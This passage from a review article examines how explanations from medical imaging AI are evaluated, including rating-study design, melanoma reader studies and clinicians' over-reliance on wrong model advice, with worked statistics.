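where a is the model's accuracy, h is the clinician's accuracy alone, t is the share of correct diagnoses that the clinician accepts, and f is the share of wrong diagnoses that the clinician accepts.

Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the clinician 80%. If the clinician accepts 70% of the model's diagnoses whether they are right or wrong, the team is right 87% of the time. Making the explanations more convincing can raise this to 90% at most, when the clinician accepts every diagnosis. Jin and colleagues prove that, in general, the team can't beat the better of its two members if plausibility is unrelated to correctness. If the clinician instead accepts 95% of the correct diagnoses and 30% of the wrong ones, the team is right 94.7% of the time.

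Jin and colleagues acknowledge that real clinicians don't simply accept or ignore advice. They also report evidence from 35 neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours on MRI scans with the help of a model and its heatmaps. The neurosurgeons rated from 0 to 10 how well each heatmap matched their own judgement. The average rating was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the model's and 3.82 when it didn't. This fits the claim that plausible explanations persuade, but neurosurgeons who had already reached the model's answer may also have rated its heatmap more highly for that reason.

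In another analysis, Jin and colleagues compared 16 heatmap methods on the same tumour-grading models. Methods with higher average plausibility also produced more misleading explanations. This is almost mathematically inevitable, because all the methods explained the same predictions, including the same errors. More worryingly, in earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, they found no significant difference in plausibility between heatmaps for correct and incorrect predictions, so the heatmaps gave clinicians little help in spotting errors.

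Other researchers reply that clinicians can't use an explanation they find implausible. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation has to be plausible to be understood, and has to be understood to be useful. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) points out that people won't use explanations they dislike, even helpful ones. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, keeps plausibility as a goal because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) takes a middle position and argues that explanations should be both plausible and faithful.

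The reply about adoption is convincing, because a radiologist who sees absurd findings every day will stop reading them. But an implausible explanation can still be understandable and useful. Jin and colleagues describe a model that identifies a bee from the flower it is sitting on. A heatmap of the flower may be confusing, but adding the word "flower" makes the model's mistake clear. In the same way, a radiologist would immediately understand "chest drain" as the reason for diagnosing a pneumothorax, and would know not to trust the model because that reason is implausible.

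Jin and colleagues' evidence comes from heatmaps, and lists of findings differ in one important respect. "Mass" makes a claim about the patient that is true or false, so a radiologist who rejects it may be correcting an error, not just expressing a preference. Clinicians' ratings are therefore worth collecting, but a high average is the wrong goal. Jin and colleagues suggest measuring how closely plausibility follows the quality of the model's decisions. Suppose two methods explain the diagnoses of a model that is right 90% of the time, and clinicians rate them from 0 to 3:

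| | Average for correct diagnoses | Average for wrong diagnoses | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.79 |
| Method B | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.37 |

Method A has the higher overall average rating, but its explanations are almost as convincing when the model is wrong as when it is right. Method B would give clinicians a much better chance of noticing an error.

### Designing a better rating study

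The raters should be several clinicians who did not choose the findings, label the images or help develop the model. For example, *Lingshu* (2025), which evaluates a medical AI model's written answers, had two radiologists from outside the project rate answers from three models on six scales. For each case, the researchers replaced the models' names with the labels Model-1, Model-2 and Model-3, assigned at random.

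The researchers measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On a scale from 0 to 3, a disagreement between 0 and 3 counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3. Researchers should calculate kappa separately for each method, because if heatmaps mostly get 0 and lists mostly get 3, pooling the ratings will produce a high kappa even if the raters can't agree on which lists are better.

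They should also report the percentage of identical ratings, which can differ from kappa as much here as it does for rare findings. Suppose two radiologists each give 57 of 60 explanations a 3 and the other three a 2, but no explanation gets a 2 from both. They agree on 90% of the explanations, yet kappa is about −0.05. Their ratings can't be used to tell better explanations from worse ones, even though both radiologists liked nearly all of them.

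Raters should record their own findings before they see any explanation, so that the model can't influence what they notice. They can then answer separate questions:

- **Correctness:** Is each listed finding present, absent or impossible to judge from this image?
- **Completeness:** Does the list leave out a finding that matters for the diagnosis?
- **Helpfulness:** Would the list help you to check the model's diagnosis?

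A single relevance score doesn't distinguish false findings from missing ones. XCBs scored 2 for adding a false consolidation, but a list that left out an important finding might also score 2, and a developer would need to fix the two problems differently.

The sample should include plenty of wrong diagnoses, which a small random sample won't provide if the model is accurate. Researchers could select 30 correct and 30 wrong diagnoses and report the ratings for each group separately. If they want an overall average, they can weight the two groups by the model's real error rate. The raters should see the model's diagnosis but not know whether it is right, as in clinical practice.

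Some of the explanations should be deliberate controls, mixed in with the real ones in the same format.

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Findings chosen at random | Whether raters check the list against the image |
| The model's list for another patient with the same diagnosis | Whether raters reward findings that suit the disease but not this patient |
| A list written by another radiologist | How high a rating a good human explanation gets |

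If the model's own lists average 2.6 and lists from other patients average 2.5, the ratings are almost no help in judging whether the model described the right patient. To test heatmaps, researchers can also replace the model's learned values with random ones. The 2026 radiology review describes an experiment in which several popular methods produced similar heatmaps even after this change. High ratings for such heatmaps can't be evidence that they explain the model.

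Raters may find it easier to compare two explanations than to give each a score. Karadag and colleagues chose comparisons because people use numerical scales differently. A comparison shows only which explanation is better, so raters also need a way to say that both are bad.

AI models are not yet a good substitute for clinicians as raters. In a study by Karadag and colleagues, the combined scores of five small AI models matched people's clear preferences 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random rankings. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that adding a plausible explanation to an answer made AI judges less reliable, a weakness that also worries Jin and colleagues. That study also tested its judges with blank images, which is a useful control for any AI rater because it can show whether the rater is judging only the text.

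Rafferty and colleagues plan to evaluate XpertCausal and the version with learned links. Clinicians could rate the two models' lists without knowing which model produced them, because both models choose from the same 11 findings and researchers can display the lists in the same format. The researchers could concentrate on X-rays where the two lists differ, since ratings of identical lists can't show which model explains better.

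## Testing whether explanations improve clinicians' diagnoses: the melanoma studies

Ratings can't show whether a list of findings improves diagnoses, so researchers also run reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose a set of images with different kinds of assistance. Two linked melanoma experiments tested lists of findings this way. The lists produced no significant improvement in the 2024 experiment and a small one in the 2025 experiment.

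### Separating the findings from the diagnosis

A reader study, like the earlier experiment on sorting emails, needs a condition in which participants see the model's answer without the reasons, because the answer alone may account for most of the gain. In 2024, Chanda and colleagues compared three conditions: no assistance, the model's diagnosis, and the diagnosis with findings. Clinicians' average accuracy was 6.1 percentage points higher with the diagnosis alone than with no assistance, and 7.0 points higher with the diagnosis and findings.

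The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity (the share of melanomas that a clinician calls melanoma) and specificity (the share of nevi that a clinician calls nevus):

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity}}{2}$$

A clinician who recognises five of seven melanomas and four of seven nevi has a sensitivity of 71.4%, a specificity of 57.1% and a balanced accuracy of 64.3%. Someone who answers "nevus" every time has a balanced accuracy of 50%, no matter how common nevi are.

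### The 2024 experiment

The 116 participants who finished the study were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 dermatologists in training and a nurse consultant. Each diagnosed 14 lesions, seven melanomas and seven nevi, and saw one image twice as a check on consistency. They diagnosed the same lesions in all three phases, which were at least two weeks apart, and the researchers did not tell them that the lesions were the same.

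In the unaided phase, clinicians also chose criteria from a list to justify each diagnosis. In the next phase, they saw the model's diagnosis, "melanoma" or "nevus". In the last phase, they also saw the model's criteria, with an outline around the relevant part of the lesion. The researchers used outlines because the dermatologists they consulted complained that heatmaps hid the lesion.

| | Unaided | Model's diagnosis | Diagnosis and findings |
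|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | not applicable | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the model when it was wrong | not applicable | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The model's diagnosis clearly improved clinicians' accuracy (P < 0.0001). Adding the findings raised accuracy by another 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (P = 0.34). Each image accounts for about seven points of an individual clinician's accuracy, so this gain amounts to one more correct diagnosis for every eight clinicians. With the findings, 52 clinicians did better than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

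The model alone had a balanced accuracy of 81%, so clinicians would have done better on average by always accepting its diagnosis. An explanation can therefore raise clinicians' accuracy just by making them agree with the model more often. Showing clinicians the findings increased their agreement with the model by a statistically significant 2.4 points. Agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 points, but this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9).

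If the model was right on 81% of the images, these figures imply that clinicians' agreement with its correct diagnoses rose from about 80% to 82%. The findings may therefore have made clinicians slightly more willing to accept the model's diagnoses, right or wrong.

Clinicians with more experience in dermoscopy gained slightly more from the findings (a correlation of 0.2). Those who rarely used dermoscopy had the highest accuracy with the diagnosis alone and the largest drop when the findings appeared. This may be because a criterion such as "polymorphous vessels" (blood vessels of varied shapes) only helps clinicians who can recognise it.

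### Trust, confidence and shared reasons

After each diagnosis, clinicians rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10. In the two assisted phases, they also rated their trust in the model's decision. Chanda and colleagues report that the findings increased confidence by 12% and trust by 18%, both highly significant.

These percentages make the changes sound larger than they were. Based on the average ratings in the paper, confidence rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 and trust from about 6.7 to 7.0, an increase of roughly 3.5% in each. The researchers most likely got the larger figures by calculating a percentage change for each image and then averaging those percentages. If one rating rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25%, although the average rating is still 3.

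Trust depended much more on whether the clinician agreed with the model. Average trust was 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they disagreed. Clinicians gave their own diagnosis for the same image, so much of the reported trust may have been agreement. The model's uncertainty had no such effect. Average trust was 6.96 when the evidence for a finding was labelled weak and 6.95 when it was labelled strong.

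Chanda and colleagues also tested whether clinicians trusted the model more when its explanations matched their own reasons. For each image, the researchers measured the overlap between the model's criteria and those the clinician had chosen in the unaided phase. They included only images where the clinician's and the model's diagnoses matched, since disagreement alone would lower trust.

| Diagnosis by both clinician and model | Correlation between overlap and trust |
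|---|---|
| Either | 0.087 |
| Melanoma | 0.23 |
| Nevus | −0.10 |

All three correlations are statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.087 means overlap accounts for less than 1% of the variation in trust (0.087² = 0.0076). Even for melanomas, it accounts for only about 5%. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with trust ratings from the phase without explanations and, as expected, found no significant correlation.

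The correlation for nevi may be negative because the model overused the criterion "melanoma simulator". Low overlap between clinicians' own lists may also have weakened the correlations, because a clinician can accept a criterion they would not have chosen.

This is a fairly direct test of whether plausible findings produce trust, and the connection was weak. A top-k score should predict an individual clinician's trust even less well, because it compares the model's list with someone else's labels. The test also doesn't show whether overlap improves diagnoses, because it excluded every case in which the clinician rejected the model's answer.

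### The 2025 experiment

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested an improved version of the model with 76 dermatologists. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 lesions, eight melanomas and eight nevi, first with the model's diagnosis and then, about three weeks later, with both its diagnosis and its findings. The experiment had no phase in which the dermatologists worked without the model. The researchers tracked eye movements with a webcam for 51 participants and with a dedicated device for the other 25.

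| Participants | Model's diagnosis | Diagnosis and findings | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 76 | 79.9% | 82.7% | 0.013 |
| 51 with a webcam | 77.8% | 81.0% | 0.018 |
| 25 with a dedicated device | 84.0% | 86.3% | 0.31 |

The overall gain of 2.8 points is about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. With the findings, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Many dermatologists would change their mind about a borderline lesion or two if they repeated the test with the same assistance, so the findings didn't necessarily harm the 20 who did worse. The smaller group's result isn't statistically significant by itself, but its gain of 2.3 points is close to the other group's 3.2.

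The dermatologists' gain did not depend on their years of experience (correlation −0.08). This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2024 result, because that experiment measured how often clinicians used dermoscopy and whether they took part in scientific work on it.

The eye-tracking results are harder to interpret. A fixation is a brief pause of the eyes on one point, lasting about 0.3 seconds on average in this experiment.

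| | Fixations when dermatologist and model agreed | Fixations when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Model's diagnosis | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Diagnosis and findings | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists looked longer when they disagreed with the model, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort. But difficult lesions could cause both the disagreement and the longer looks. Disagreement added 5.4 fixations without the model's findings and 6.0 with them, so the findings made little difference to how closely dermatologists examined disputed cases.

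Displaying the findings added two or three fixations per image, or about a second of looking. Some increase was inevitable because the screen contained more text and outlines. Eye tracking can't determine why someone looked, as Chanda and colleagues acknowledge, so the extra fixations don't show that dermatologists checked the findings against the lesion.

### Did a shorter list make the difference?

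The 2025 paper suggests several reasons for its better result. One is that it showed only the model's most confident explanation, while the 2024 experiment showed all of them, including those with low confidence. The researchers argue that the longer lists may have confused people, and that the most confident finding is the most likely to be correct.

The 2024 paper instead describes a display that showed clinicians every finding with a confidence above 0.7, or only the top finding if none reached that level. No finding reached 0.7 in 496 of the 1,714 image readings (29%), so clinicians already saw a single finding in those cases. The displays were also the same length whenever exactly one finding passed the cut-off. If this description is right, list length could have mattered only on the remaining images.

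The experiments also differed in many other ways:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy of the model | 81% | 86.5% |
| How the model diagnosed melanoma | At least two melanoma criteria detected | A separate output for the diagnosis |
| Ratings for each image | Confidence and trust | None |
| Different lesions used | 196 | 48 |
| Phases before the findings appeared | Two | One |

Clinicians have more to gain from following a better model's advice. Dropping the ratings may also have let dermatologists focus more on the lesion. The researchers mention both possibilities.

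In the 2024 model, the detected criteria determined the diagnosis. The 2025 model predicted the diagnosis separately from the criteria, using the same internal features, so that it could also learn from images without annotated criteria. This improved the model's accuracy but removed the guarantee that its diagnosis depended on the criteria. The clinicians' gain in 2025 is therefore evidence that reported criteria can help them even when the model's diagnosis may not be based on those criteria.

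The difference between the 2024 and 2025 results may also be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals for the gain, calculated from the published P values, are roughly −1 to 3 points in 2024 and 0.6 to 5 points in 2025. The gains differ by 1.9 points, with an interval of about −1 to 5, so the two results are statistically compatible. Among clinicians whose accuracy changed, 60% improved in 2024 and 63% in 2025.

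To isolate list length, researchers would have to use one model and one set of lesions, all with at least two confident findings. They could compare four displays:

| Display | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | Baseline |
| Diagnosis and the most confident finding | The 2025 display |
| Diagnosis and one confident finding chosen at random | A short list without the advantage of picking the best finding |
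| Diagnosis and all confident findings | The longer 2024 display |

If clinicians did better with the random finding than with the full list, the benefit would come from seeing fewer findings. If only the most confident finding helped more than the full list, the benefit would come from the quality of that finding. Every display should use the same outlines and wording, because neither melanoma experiment separated the effect of naming a criterion from the effect of showing where it was.

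Such an experiment would need about 180 dermatologists, each reading 16 lesions with each of two displays, to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. This estimate is based on the variation between dermatologists in the 2025 experiment. With four displays, each dermatologist would have to do 64 readings, spread over several sessions because participants in a pilot for the 2025 experiment got tired after 20 images.

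### Order, images and missing information

In both experiments, every participant saw the findings last. By then they had practised the task, become familiar with the model and seen the same lesions at least once. Any of these could have raised their accuracy, though boredom or less careful work could have lowered it.

Chanda and colleagues argue that memory probably had little influence, citing research in which physicians were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before. But that research used radiology images, and dermatologists could also improve with practice without remembering any particular lesion.

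Researchers can remove this problem by having half of the participants see the findings first. Suppose practice adds p points and the findings add e. People who see the findings in the second session improve by p + e, while people who see them in the first session change by p − e. Half the difference between the two groups is e:

$$\frac{(p+e)-(p-e)}{2} = e$$

If practice adds two points and the findings add one, the groups change by 3 and 1 points, and half the difference is 1, the correct effect of the findings. With a fixed order, the measured gain would be 3 points, all of it attributed to the findings. Practice could account for the entire 2025 gain in this way, although the data don't show that it did.

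Another option is to show each participant every lesion only once and assign the type of assistance at random. This also prevents participants from diagnosing a lesion they remember, but it needs more participants because some will get harder lesions with one type of assistance than with the other.

The number of lesions matters as well as the number of clinicians. In the 2025 study, about 25 dermatologists saw each of the 48 lesions. If the findings for one lesion persuaded 12 of them to correct their diagnosis, the average accuracy of all 76 dermatologists would rise by one percentage point, more than a third of the reported gain. The P value of 0.013 accounts for chance in the selection of dermatologists but not of lesions. An analysis that accounted for both would better predict results for new patients.

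Half of the lesions in each experiment were melanomas, far more than a dermatologist would see in practice. Suppose a dermatologist has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%. If half of the lesions are melanomas, 84% of those the dermatologist calls melanoma really are. If only 2% are melanomas, this falls to 10%. Balanced accuracy is the same in both settings, but the number of unnecessary operations is very different.

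All the lesions in these experiments had been suspicious enough for a biopsy. Most lesions in ordinary practice are clearly benign, and dermatologists may also behave differently when melanoma is rare. Participants had only the image, and did not know the patient's age or history or whether the lesion had changed. A finding such as "grey patterns" might change a dermatologist's decision when there is only an image to go on, but add little when the patient reports that the mole has doubled in size.

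Balanced accuracy also gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm when half the set is melanomas. In the 2024 study, clinicians could answer "nevus (leave in)", "nevus (excise)" or "melanoma", and the researchers counted both nevus answers as one diagnosis. A clinician who chose "nevus (excise)" for a melanoma was therefore marked wrong, although the melanoma would have been removed. Reporting decisions to excise alongside diagnoses would show whether the findings changed anything that matters to patients.

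### Results from other specialties

Studies of other diagnoses have found a similar pattern. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports the accuracy of the 35 neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study, who graded brain tumours unaided, then with a model's answer, and finally with the answer and a heatmap. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, nine sonographers and a doctor training in obstetrics estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images under the same three conditions.

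| Task | Unaided | Model's answer | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing melanoma, 2024 (balanced accuracy) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Grading brain tumours (accuracy) | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Estimating fetal age (average error) | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

In each case, about 85% of the improvement came from the answer alone, and the further gain from the explanation was not statistically significant. The explanations always came last, so practice may have contributed to these small gains. In the brain tumour experiment, 31% of the changes that neurosurgeons made after seeing the heatmap were wrong.

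None of these results proves that explanations have no effect. The ultrasound study had only ten participants and used a statistical test meant for separate groups of people, which usually makes it harder to detect a change within the same group. The study would probably have missed a benefit of the size reported for melanoma in 2025.

Most studies of concept-based explanations in other specialties collect clinicians' ratings but don't test whether the explanations improve diagnoses. An exception is the study in which seven radiologists improved their prostate cancer scores with interactive concepts. The systematic review found 51 evaluations with clinicians, six of which used concept-based explanations. In the largest of these six, 46 clinicians at six hospitals assessed explanations for ultrasound scans of fetal growth and judged them useful in about 75% of cases.

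*Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that explains Gleason patterns, the growth patterns pathologists use to judge how aggressive a prostate cancer is. The model marks areas of tissue with terms such as "poorly formed glands". A team of 54 pathologists helped develop the terms and label 1,015 images. The model's maps of Gleason patterns overlapped with the pathologists' slightly more than those of a model trained on the patterns directly (Dice score 0.713 compared with 0.691).

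Mittmann and colleagues did not test whether pathologists grade cancers better with these explanations. Such a test would need a good reference standard. A biopsy can establish whether a lesion is a melanoma, but pathologists often disagree about Gleason patterns in the same tissue. Researchers could compare the pathologists' grades with the consensus of a separate panel, or with how the patients' cancers later progressed.

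Other work on Gleason grading and melanoma has also relied on clinicians' opinions. In *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI in clinical practice?*, 15 pathologists rated and ranked five explanation methods, and most found the explanations helpful. In *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025), three dermatologists answered questionnaires about six sample reports from a system that measures a lesion's asymmetry, border and colour. They approved of the measurements, but the study did not compare their diagnoses with and without the reports.

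### Evidence from clinical practice

Some studies have involved real patients, but they haven't tested the effect of a list of findings. Allen and colleagues describe a study in which dermatologists examined patients, decided what to do about each suspicious lesion, and could then revise their decisions after seeing an AI system's assessment. Their sensitivity and specificity improved, and unnecessary removals of benign moles fell by 19.2%. This is much closer to a benefit for patients than a score on 16 photographs.

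*Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* compared an AI system's diagnoses with those of dermatologists at several German hospitals and found that the system had higher balanced accuracy. The researchers note that they did not examine explainability or whether the system would have changed the dermatologists' decisions.

The systematic review identified four evaluations of explanations in real or nearly real clinical work, with mixed results. In one, 45 emergency physicians received a model's predictions and heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19, but did not change their diagnoses. In another, clinicians at three centres graded narrowed neck arteries significantly better when using an explainable system that analysed ultrasound videos in real time.

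The review, which covers papers up to November 2025, found no randomised controlled trials of explanations in clinical practice. A melanoma trial could show dermatologists the model's diagnosis for every patient and randomise whether they also see the findings. Researchers could then compare missed melanomas and unnecessary excisions between the two groups, provided they followed up patients whose lesions were not removed.

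## Measuring whether clinicians follow wrong advice

Explanations can raise clinicians' average accuracy while making them more likely to accept the model's mistakes, a problem called over-reliance. In the 2024 melanoma experiment by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians accepted slightly more of the model's wrong diagnoses when they saw its findings, but the difference could have been due to chance. Researchers have to report results separately for right and wrong advice to detect over-reliance.

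### How an average can hide the harm

If q is the share of cases on which the model is right, a group's average accuracy is

$$A = q\,A_{\text{right advice}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{wrong advice}}$$

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 images, and unaided clinicians are 75% accurate on both those 80 and the other 20. With the model's advice and findings, their accuracy rises to 85% on the 80 images and falls to 50% on the 20. Their overall accuracy rises from 75% to 78%, even though they do far worse on the images the model gets wrong.

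If the model were right 95% of the time and clinicians responded in the same way, their average accuracy would rise to 83%. The model would give wrong advice about fewer patients, but clinicians would be just as likely to follow that advice.

When there are two answers, accuracy under wrong advice is the share of clinicians who reject the advice. With more than two, a clinician can reject a wrong diagnosis and choose another wrong one, so researchers should report agreement with the advice and accuracy separately. They should also report results for wrong "benign" and wrong "malignant" advice separately, because accepting the first can delay cancer treatment, while accepting the second may lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

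### Recording a first answer

A clinician who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. To tell whether the advice caused the mistake, researchers can ask for a diagnosis before and after showing the advice. For example, clinicians could make 20 decisions between "benign" and "malignant", first alone and then with advice from a model that is wrong each time.

| Answer before the advice | Answer after the advice | Decisions |
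|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 |

The clinicians end up agreeing with the wrong advice in nine of the 20 decisions (45%). But they began with the right answer in 14, and changed their minds after seeing the advice in only four of those (29%). For right advice, the corresponding figure is the share of initially wrong answers that clinicians correct. Giving a first answer may make clinicians more careful, so the result may not apply to software that displays its diagnosis immediately.

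Numerical estimates need a different measure. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, the 2025 study of fetal age, used the weight of advice, which is how far a clinician moves towards the model's estimate:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{first estimate} - \text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate} - \text{model's estimate}}$$

A clinician who first estimates 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 220 and settles on 210 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Ignoring the model gives 0, and adopting its estimate gives 1.

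The study defined over-reliance as moving towards the model's estimate when the clinician's first estimate was closer to the truth. Under-reliance was failing to move towards the model's estimate when it was closer. Neither definition depends on whether the final estimate was more accurate than the first. If the true age in the example is 209 days, the clinician's first estimate was 9 days off and the model's was 11 days off, so moving to 210 counts as over-reliance even though it cuts the clinician's error to one day.

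The explanations in this study compared parts of each scan with earlier scans rather than listing findings. They did not significantly change the ten clinicians' average weight of advice, which was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them. When clinicians saw the explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance, so the larger problem was that they ignored a model that was usually more accurate than they were. Responses varied widely among clinicians. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%.

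Researchers should measure trust separately from reliance, because the two can move in opposite directions. In the same study, average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, while the weight of advice rose slightly. Neither change was statistically significant, but from the questionnaire alone, clinicians would have seemed to be relying on the model less.

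### Lay people sorting emails and identifying birds

Bogani and colleagues tested lists of concepts and reported how people responded to right and wrong advice. Their 705 participants were lay people recruited online, not clinicians. The email experiment described earlier had 363 of them, and the other 342 classified birds as one of two sparrow species.

Each experiment had four conditions: no help, the model's label, the label with six concepts, and the label with six concepts that participants could edit. Editing a concept made the model recompute its label. Each participant judged ten items, and the model labeled eight of them correctly. The researchers did not tell participants whether their answers were correct.

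For emails, people who could edit the concepts were no more accurate overall than those given fixed concepts, who reached 83%. All three kinds of help were significantly better than no help, but they did not differ significantly from one another.

The concepts made more difference when the model was wrong. People who saw the label and concepts correctly classified about 68% of the emails the model got wrong, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (P = 0.047). In the paper's statistical analysis, the unaided group and the group with editable concepts fall between these two. The concepts therefore seem to have protected people from being misled by the label, without making them significantly better than people who had no help.

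The results for birds were different:

| | No help | Label | Label and concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Birds the model got right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| Birds the model got wrong | about 69% | about 55% | about 50% | 60% |

Bogani and colleagues report the 60% in the text of their paper. The other three figures in the last row are estimates calculated from the published averages. With the label and concepts, for example, overall accuracy was 82%. The eight birds with right advice contributed 0.8 × 90%, or 72 points, so the two with wrong advice must have contributed the other 10, an accuracy of 50%. Because the published figures are rounded, the estimates could be off by four or five points.

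Overall, both groups that saw concepts were significantly more accurate than the unaided group, but the group that saw only the label was not. Neither concept group was significantly more accurate than the label-only group. All three kinds of help significantly improved accuracy on the birds the model got right.

None of the differences on the birds the model got wrong was statistically significant. The difference between no help and the label with concepts came close, with a P value of 0.058 after correction for 12 comparisons. Without that correction it would have been about 0.005, so the harm may well be real. The evidence that the concepts were worse than the label alone is much weaker, because the estimated difference between those two groups in the paper's statistical model was almost zero.

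The unaided group may also have been unusually careful. Bogani and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check. Of the 196 people excluded for this, 130 were in the unaided bird group, which left only 85 participants in that group. If careless people were more likely to fail, excluding them would inflate unaided accuracy and exaggerate the harm from wrong advice.

Both tasks had two possible answers, so the results also show how often people accepted the model's advice. The email figures below for right advice are calculated from the averages.

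| | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, label | about 88% | 45% | 43 points |
| Emails, label and concepts | about 87% | 32% | 55 points |
| Birds, label | 85% | about 45% | 40 points |
| Birds, label and concepts | 90% | about 50% | 40 points |
| Birds, editable concepts | 89% | 40% | 49 points |

With emails, the concepts hardly changed how often people accepted right advice but made them reject more of the wrong advice. With birds, people who saw fixed concepts accepted slightly more of both, so they were no better at telling right advice from wrong. One possible reason is that most people know what a suspicious email looks like and could judge the model's reasons, while few can tell sparrow species apart. But each group gave only about 170 answers to items with wrong advice, so chance could account for part of the difference between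 the email and bird results.

### What editing the concepts achieved

About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with birds). Participants changed concepts more often when the model had detected them wrongly (22% with emails and 33% with birds) than when it had detected them correctly (9% with emails and 5% with birds).

For birds, accuracy was 88% on images where people made an edit and 79% on images where they didn't. For emails, editing made no significant difference (82% and 83%). Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help most when the task is difficult and the concepts are easy to see.

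Another reason may lie in the models themselves. When the researchers gave the bird model the true concepts, it labelled all 59 test images correctly, so correcting the concepts could repair its mistakes. Replacing the email model's predicted concepts with the true ones raised its accuracy only from 92.3% to 93%. A person could therefore correct every concept in a misclassified email and still get the wrong label. Developers can compare a model's accuracy with predicted and true concepts before recruiting any clinicians.

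After excluding people who never edited, Bogani and colleagues found that accuracy with editable bird concepts was 86%, significantly better than the 79% with the label alone (P = 0.049). Accuracy with editable concepts was 65% on birds with wrong advice. But people who choose to edit may also be more careful. The researchers reply that the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement with emails. That makes carefulness a less likely explanation, though it could matter more with birds, which were the harder task. The fairest way to estimate the benefit of offering editable concepts is to include everyone who received them.

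Responses to the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly overall between the three groups that had a model, in either experiment. But people who actually edited concepts agreed less than the label group that the system could outperform a novice. For birds, their median was 4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5 in the label group. Editing may have made the model's mistakes more noticeable without making people less accurate.

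### Dermatology clinicians who could edit the findings

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave a list of editable findings to 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each clinician diagnosed ten skin images showing either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A bottleneck model predicted 22 findings, such as "plaque" and "scale", and used them to predict whether the lesion was malignant. The model classified 70% of the images correctly. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

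Seven of the 12 clinicians edited findings, making 93 changes in total. On images where they made a change, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% on the other images. Furby and colleagues interpret this as better calibrated trust, because 65.6% is closer to the model's accuracy of 70%.

But a clinician can agree with the model as often as it is right and still agree on the wrong images. Suppose a model is right about seven images out of ten, and a clinician agrees with seven of its diagnoses. The clinician gets all ten images right if those are the seven correct diagnoses, but only four if they include the three wrong ones. Clinicians were also probably more likely to edit the findings when they already doubted the diagnosis, in which case the doubt caused the editing, not the reverse.

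The published averages allow a rough estimate of over-reliance. Across the 120 decisions, clinicians agreed with the model's original diagnosis 77.5% of the time and were right 78.3% of the time. If they were choosing between malignant and benign, they must have accepted about 90% of the model's correct diagnoses and about half of its wrong ones. So even experts with an editable list accepted many of the model's mistakes. There was no unaided group, so we can't tell how many of these mistakes they would have made without the model.

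Editing the findings didn't clearly improve the final diagnoses. Clinicians who edited were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. Only 14 of the 93 changes to the findings altered the model's diagnosis. The study also had no group that saw the diagnosis without the findings, so it can't separate the effect of the findings from that of the diagnosis.

Furby and colleagues did make that comparison in a second experiment, in which 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack. The concepts described the cards, for example the total value of a player's hand. With an accurate model, players who saw the concepts made the correct move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only the model's suggestion. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. Each group had 13 players, so the sizes of these gains are very uncertain,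 and the researchers did not report results separately for right and wrong suggestions.

### Explained advice on chest X-rays

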